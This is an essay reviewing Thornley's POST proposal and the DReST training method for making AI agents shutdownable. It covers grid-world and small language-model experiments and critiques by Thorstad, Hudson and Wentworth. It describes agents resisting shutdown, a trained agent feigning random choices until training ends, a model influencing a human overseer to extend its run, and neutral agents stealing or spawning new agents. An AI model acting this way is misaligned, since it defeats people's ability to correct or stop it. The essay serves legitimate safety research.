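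In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) explain why several other proposals do badly on this test. One is to make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible. Developers would then have to maintain a false belief in an agent that is good at finding things out. Thornley adds that this belief could distort the agent's other beliefs. For example, if its understanding of physics implies that people can shut it down, it might start looking for new laws of physics. Another proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, as in the Off-Switch Game. This seems to require an agent that already aims to do what its user wants, so developers would first have to solve the alignment problem. A third is to give the agent a goal that covers only a limited period, after which it prefers to shut down. Developers would only have to choose the length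 of that period, but there may be no period long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *safe interruptibility* comes closer. Trainers interrupt the agent in a special way and use a learning algorithm that never rewards it for avoiding shutdown. In a grid-world test by Jan Leike and colleagues, an agent trained with Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. Safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy-gradient methods such as A2C, which adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions directly. Even where it does work, the agent might generalise wrongly and resist shutdown once deployed. Training for preference gaps does work with policy-gradient methods, so it can at least be tried on agents trained that way.

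### A third line of defence

Thornley describes full alignment and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as the first two lines of defence, and offers POST as a third. Developers might fail to establish the first two for four reasons:

1. They may reward the wrong behaviour.
2. The agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards.
3. They can't check what the agent has learned.
4. The agent may start working against them partway through training.

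Thornley blames much of this on complexity, since both conditions depend on what people want. POST avoids the first problem almost entirely, because a trainer only has to count timesteps. Thornley also expects POST to help with the second problem, citing research suggesting that neural networks learn simple patterns more easily than complex ones.

The third problem is harder to avoid. Developers can easily check whether an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, but safety depends on the agent also refusing to give up anything for better odds of a long run. An agent can have all the required preference gaps and still make that trade, so developers have to test for Neutrality separately, in situations that resemble real use.

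POST helps least with the fourth problem. An agent that wants to stay on, and knows that it is in training, could choose at random until training ends and then act on its real preference. Its choices in training would look perfect. Developers would have to instil POST before the agent was capable of this deception. They can at least start early, because an agent doesn't need to understand human wishes to learn POST.

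Developers must get POST right the first time, but if it holds, they get more than one attempt at everything else. Thornley's case therefore rests on POST being simpler than the condition they would otherwise have to get right the first time.

### How to reward random choice

An agent trained on ordinary rewards doesn't learn to choose at random. If the agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one of its best policies takes the same action every time it is in a given state. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed a reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), that depends on choices the agent can't remember.

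The agent plays a series of runs in the same small grid world, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. Each run looks the same to the agent as the ones before it. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns the reward

*λ*^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *k* is the number of possible lengths, *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and *m* is the greatest value of coins the agent could have collected at this length. Thornley and colleagues set *λ*, a constant between 0 and 1, to 0.9.

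The first factor makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has already chosen it. With two possible lengths, its values are:

| Earlier runs in the series | Factor for a short run | Factor for a long run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one short run | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| ten short runs | 0.59 | 1.69 |

An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths, but the best an agent without one can do is choose at random. Over two runs in which it collects everything available, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 1.949, while one that chooses each length with equal probability earns about 2.001 on average.

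The second factor, *c*/*m*, removes the advantage of long runs. Suppose the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Collecting it earns 2/2 in the short run and 3/3 in the long one, so the agent gains nothing by running longer, but it still loses reward if it settles for a worse coin. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises the expected total reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

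Outside a grid world, *m* may be very hard to calculate, because it requires knowing the best result an agent could achieve in a given time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) says that a rough estimate is enough. The agent might then favour one length somewhat, but it would still choose randomly, and the argument for Neutrality requires only that.

### What the trained agents learned

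Thornley and colleagues tested the method in nine grid worlds on very simple agents that used a table of situations instead of a neural network. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins well at each length, and this didn't take many more runs than teaching ordinary agents to collect coins.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and scored them on two measures in grid worlds they had not met in training. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. *Neutrality*, here a measurement and not Thornley's condition, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, both scored 0.74 for usefulness and scored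 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. In a single grid world, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79% of the time.

Agents trained with ordinary rewards did better than DReST agents in the grid worlds used for training but worse in new ones, where the DReST agents were 11% more useful with PPO and 18% more useful with A2C. The result surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that random choice keeps agents from overfitting to their training worlds.

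They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. After training, on types of task they had not seen before, both models split their choices almost evenly between the good short run and the good long run, and almost never chose a bad one.

A harder test used prompts in which the length of the run was uncertain. In each of 500 prompts, the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This trade would raise its expected score, so a model that maximised expected score would accept it, while a neutral model would always refuse.

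| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a long run when lengths are certain | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying for a longer run | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying is the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The models had trained only on runs whose length was certain, so *Towards Shutdownable Agents* supports Thornley's prediction that POST training will also make an agent less willing to make sacrifices for longer runs. Greater randomness can't explain the result, because it would have raised Llama's 41.8% towards 50%, and the figure fell.

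In further tests, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every length, as a neutral agent should. It was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown made no difference to the score at any length, and weakly avoided it when it lowered every score. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when this improved its score at every length. It had learned something broader than Neutrality, which made it safer on those prompts but less consistent with the theory.

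These figures are still far from "never". If Qwen had a 29.7% chance of paying in each of ten independent choices, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once. An operator could reduce this by always taking the model's most likely answer, since that answer is to pay on only 0.6% of prompts. But a model that leans even slightly towards one length would then choose that length every time, and so would have a preference between lengths by Thornley's definition.

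In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, was given prompts in which it could gain a longer run by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All these tests use short written choices, while the agents that worry Thornley would work for hours with real tools. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that operate computers and browse the web.

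The experiments show that developers can train simple agents to satisfy POST fairly well. But the test of progress requires comparing how well POST and an aversion to tampering survive in new situations, and Cullen and colleagues didn't train any models to have that aversion. They acknowledge that POST would make a poor failsafe if it is as hard to instil robustly as alignment, and they leave the comparison to future work.

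### The agent that would rather steal

Even a perfectly trained agent would sometimes behave recklessly. In Thornley's *Work or Steal* example, the money-earning agent steals $2 instead of earning $1 honestly, although the theft will probably get it shut down before it can earn another $100.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running tomorrow | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total if shut down before tomorrow | $1 | $2 |
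| Total if still running tomorrow | $101 | $102 |
| Expected total | $100 | $3 |

By stealing, the agent leaves its user with an expected $3 instead of $100.

An agent that maximised expected dollars would steal only if the theft brought in more than $99, because shutdown would take away its chance of earning $100 tomorrow. The prospect of shutdown doesn't deter the neutral agent from any theft worth more than the dollar it could earn honestly. People who build neutral agents can therefore use shutdown to stop an agent that misbehaves, but not to deter it from misbehaving.

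Thornley replies that every approach short of full alignment will produce agents that sometimes make choices people dislike. An agent that makes a bad choice and then lets people shut it down is also much less dangerous than one that makes the same choice and resists. After shutting it down, people can retrain it to care about not stealing and keep correcting it until its recklessness no longer does harm.

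This works well for thefts of $2. The harm is small, somebody notices it, and the correction only has to make stealing worth less to the agent than working. It works less well if the first mistake is very large, because retraining can't undo a disaster. It also depends on people noticing the mistake, and on each round of retraining leaving POST intact. Developers still have to teach the agent what people care about, which POST was supposed to make less urgent, but they can now learn from mistakes that are small enough to survive.

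### The tax-dodger's argument

Thorstad treats this recklessness as a fault in the agent's reasoning, comparing the agent to a tax-dodger who forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley's reply to the similar case of the smashed windscreen also applies here. A neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so its reasoning doesn't lead it to anything it ranks below another option it had.

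This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help the user. In *Work or Steal*, the user would much rather have $101 and a running agent than $2 and a shut-down agent. From the user's point of view, the agent does reason like the tax-dodger, and the user bears the loss.

Thorstad makes this point with the grid worlds. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 101, an ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collects 101, while a neutral agent averages 51. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues score usefulness separately for each game length. They chose this measure because maximising the number of coins would require a preference for longer games, and they accept that it differs from everyday usefulness.

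When the agent chooses between two lengths by a fair coin toss, it can lose at most half the coins. It can lose much more when lengths are uncertain, because it then stops choosing at random. Suppose pressing the button takes a step in which the agent could have collected one coin, and the game occasionally ends early or late whatever the agent does.

| | Ignore the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
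| Chance of a long game | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Coins in a short game | 1 | 0 |
| Coins in a long game | 101 | 100 |
| Expected coins | 2 | 99 |

Ignoring the button yields one more coin at each length, so a neutral agent reliably ignores it and forgoes about 98% of the coins it could expect. This choice has the same form as the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. Designers can't remove the loss while keeping the protection against resisting shutdown, because both come from the agent's refusal to give up coins for a longer run.

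The loss matters less if people control how long the agent runs. A user who wants the agent to keep working can leave it on, and the agent will use the extra time as well as it can. It loses out only when it would have to secure the extra time itself. Thornley also counts only a particular signal as shutdown, so a robot can still recharge its battery or avoid traffic. In the grid worlds, every ending counts as shutdown and the agent alone decides whether to delay it, so a working agent would face this loss less often than the grid-world agents do.

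Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown dangerously. This is a fair point, particularly because a neutral agent loses performance even if the first two lines of defence have worked. An agent that fully shared its user's goals within each length would still pass up the 99 coins.

### Planning for a one-in-a-thousand chance

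Hudson objects that agents like Thornley's treat a very small chance of persisting through a shutdown command as a certainty. Recall, for example, the agent that can take $1 now or invest and receive $3 later. Suppose people have announced a shutdown that has a 0.999 chance of happening before the investment pays off.

| | Take $1 now | Invest |
|---|---|---|
| Total if shut down first (probability 0.999) | $1 | $0 |
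| Total if still running (probability 0.001) | $1 | $3 |
| Expected total | $1 | $0.003 |
| Sum under Neutrality+ | 2 | 3 |

If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent compares 3 with 2 and invests. On average, its user gets a third of a cent instead of a dollar.

"Guaranteed" is slightly too strong for this example. An agent certain of surviving would invest whenever the later payment was larger than the earlier one. This agent invests only if the later payment is more than twice as large, because it gives the short run as much weight as the long one. But the difference almost disappears when there are many possible lengths. Suppose the agent could run for 1 to 100 timesteps, and the investment pays off at the second timestep. Money taken now counts at all 100 lengths and the later payment counts at 99, so the agent invests if the later payment is just over 1% larger, even if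 people will almost certainly shut it down after the first timestep.

Thornley answers that designers can change the scale. To plan as though shutdown had a probability of 0.999, the agent would have to count a dollar in the short run 999 times as much as a dollar in the long run. But designers set the scale in training, while the chance of shutdown changes from day to day. An agent trained with a scale suited to ordinary days will plan badly on the day somebody announces a shutdown, and one trained for that day will hardly invest at all on the others.

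The safety argument doesn't strictly require this drawback. To leave its shutdown button alone, an agent needs to ignore how its own actions affect the time of shutdown. Neutrality+ also makes it ignore what it learns about a shutdown it can't influence, such as a date on a calendar.

The wasted investment isn't resistance to shutdown, since the agent does nothing to make its survival more likely. But the agent may still fall short of Carey and Everitt's requirement that a shutdown should do no harm, because it gives so little weight to an almost certain shutdown that it could leave a lot of work half finished.

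Thornley makes much the same complaint about utility indifference, whose agents invest for the long term even when they are extremely likely to be shut down first. Agents with preference gaps still have this fault, but to a lesser degree, because a neutral agent gives some weight to the short run. Hudson's own design has a version of it, since its agents forecast their rewards as though they will refuse every update.

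### Beyond incomplete preferences

In *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, John Wentworth regards incomplete revealed preferences as only the first level of the problem. Thornley uses "preference" to mean revealed preference, which an observer can infer from an agent's choices. If Wentworth is right, an agent could make exactly the choices that POST requires and most of the shutdown problem would still be unsolved.

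POST leaves open what counts as shutdown. An agent could be neutral about when its main program stops while its other programs carry on, or neutral about receiving a signal that it then ignores. Thornley defines shutdown as a particular signal, and this definition is much easier to state and check than a definition of manipulation, so here the difficulty has moved to an easier problem. But somebody still has to make sure that the signal stops everything people want to stop.

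It is harder to settle what the agent should do after the signal, because POST has no equivalent of the second goal that Wentworth's agent would switch to. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal conceded that POST alone guarantees nothing about new agents, and that a neutral agent would create them if doing so looked good enough at every possible trajectory length.

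The defender's reply was that a neutral agent won't go to the trouble of creating them secretly just to avoid an early shutdown, so people will probably notice and can correct the agent. Developers still have to decide what a good shutdown involves. For an agent that runs a company's payments, it might mean completing some transfers and cancelling others. Like full alignment, these instructions depend on what people want, but they cover much less of the agent's behaviour and developers can test them before release.
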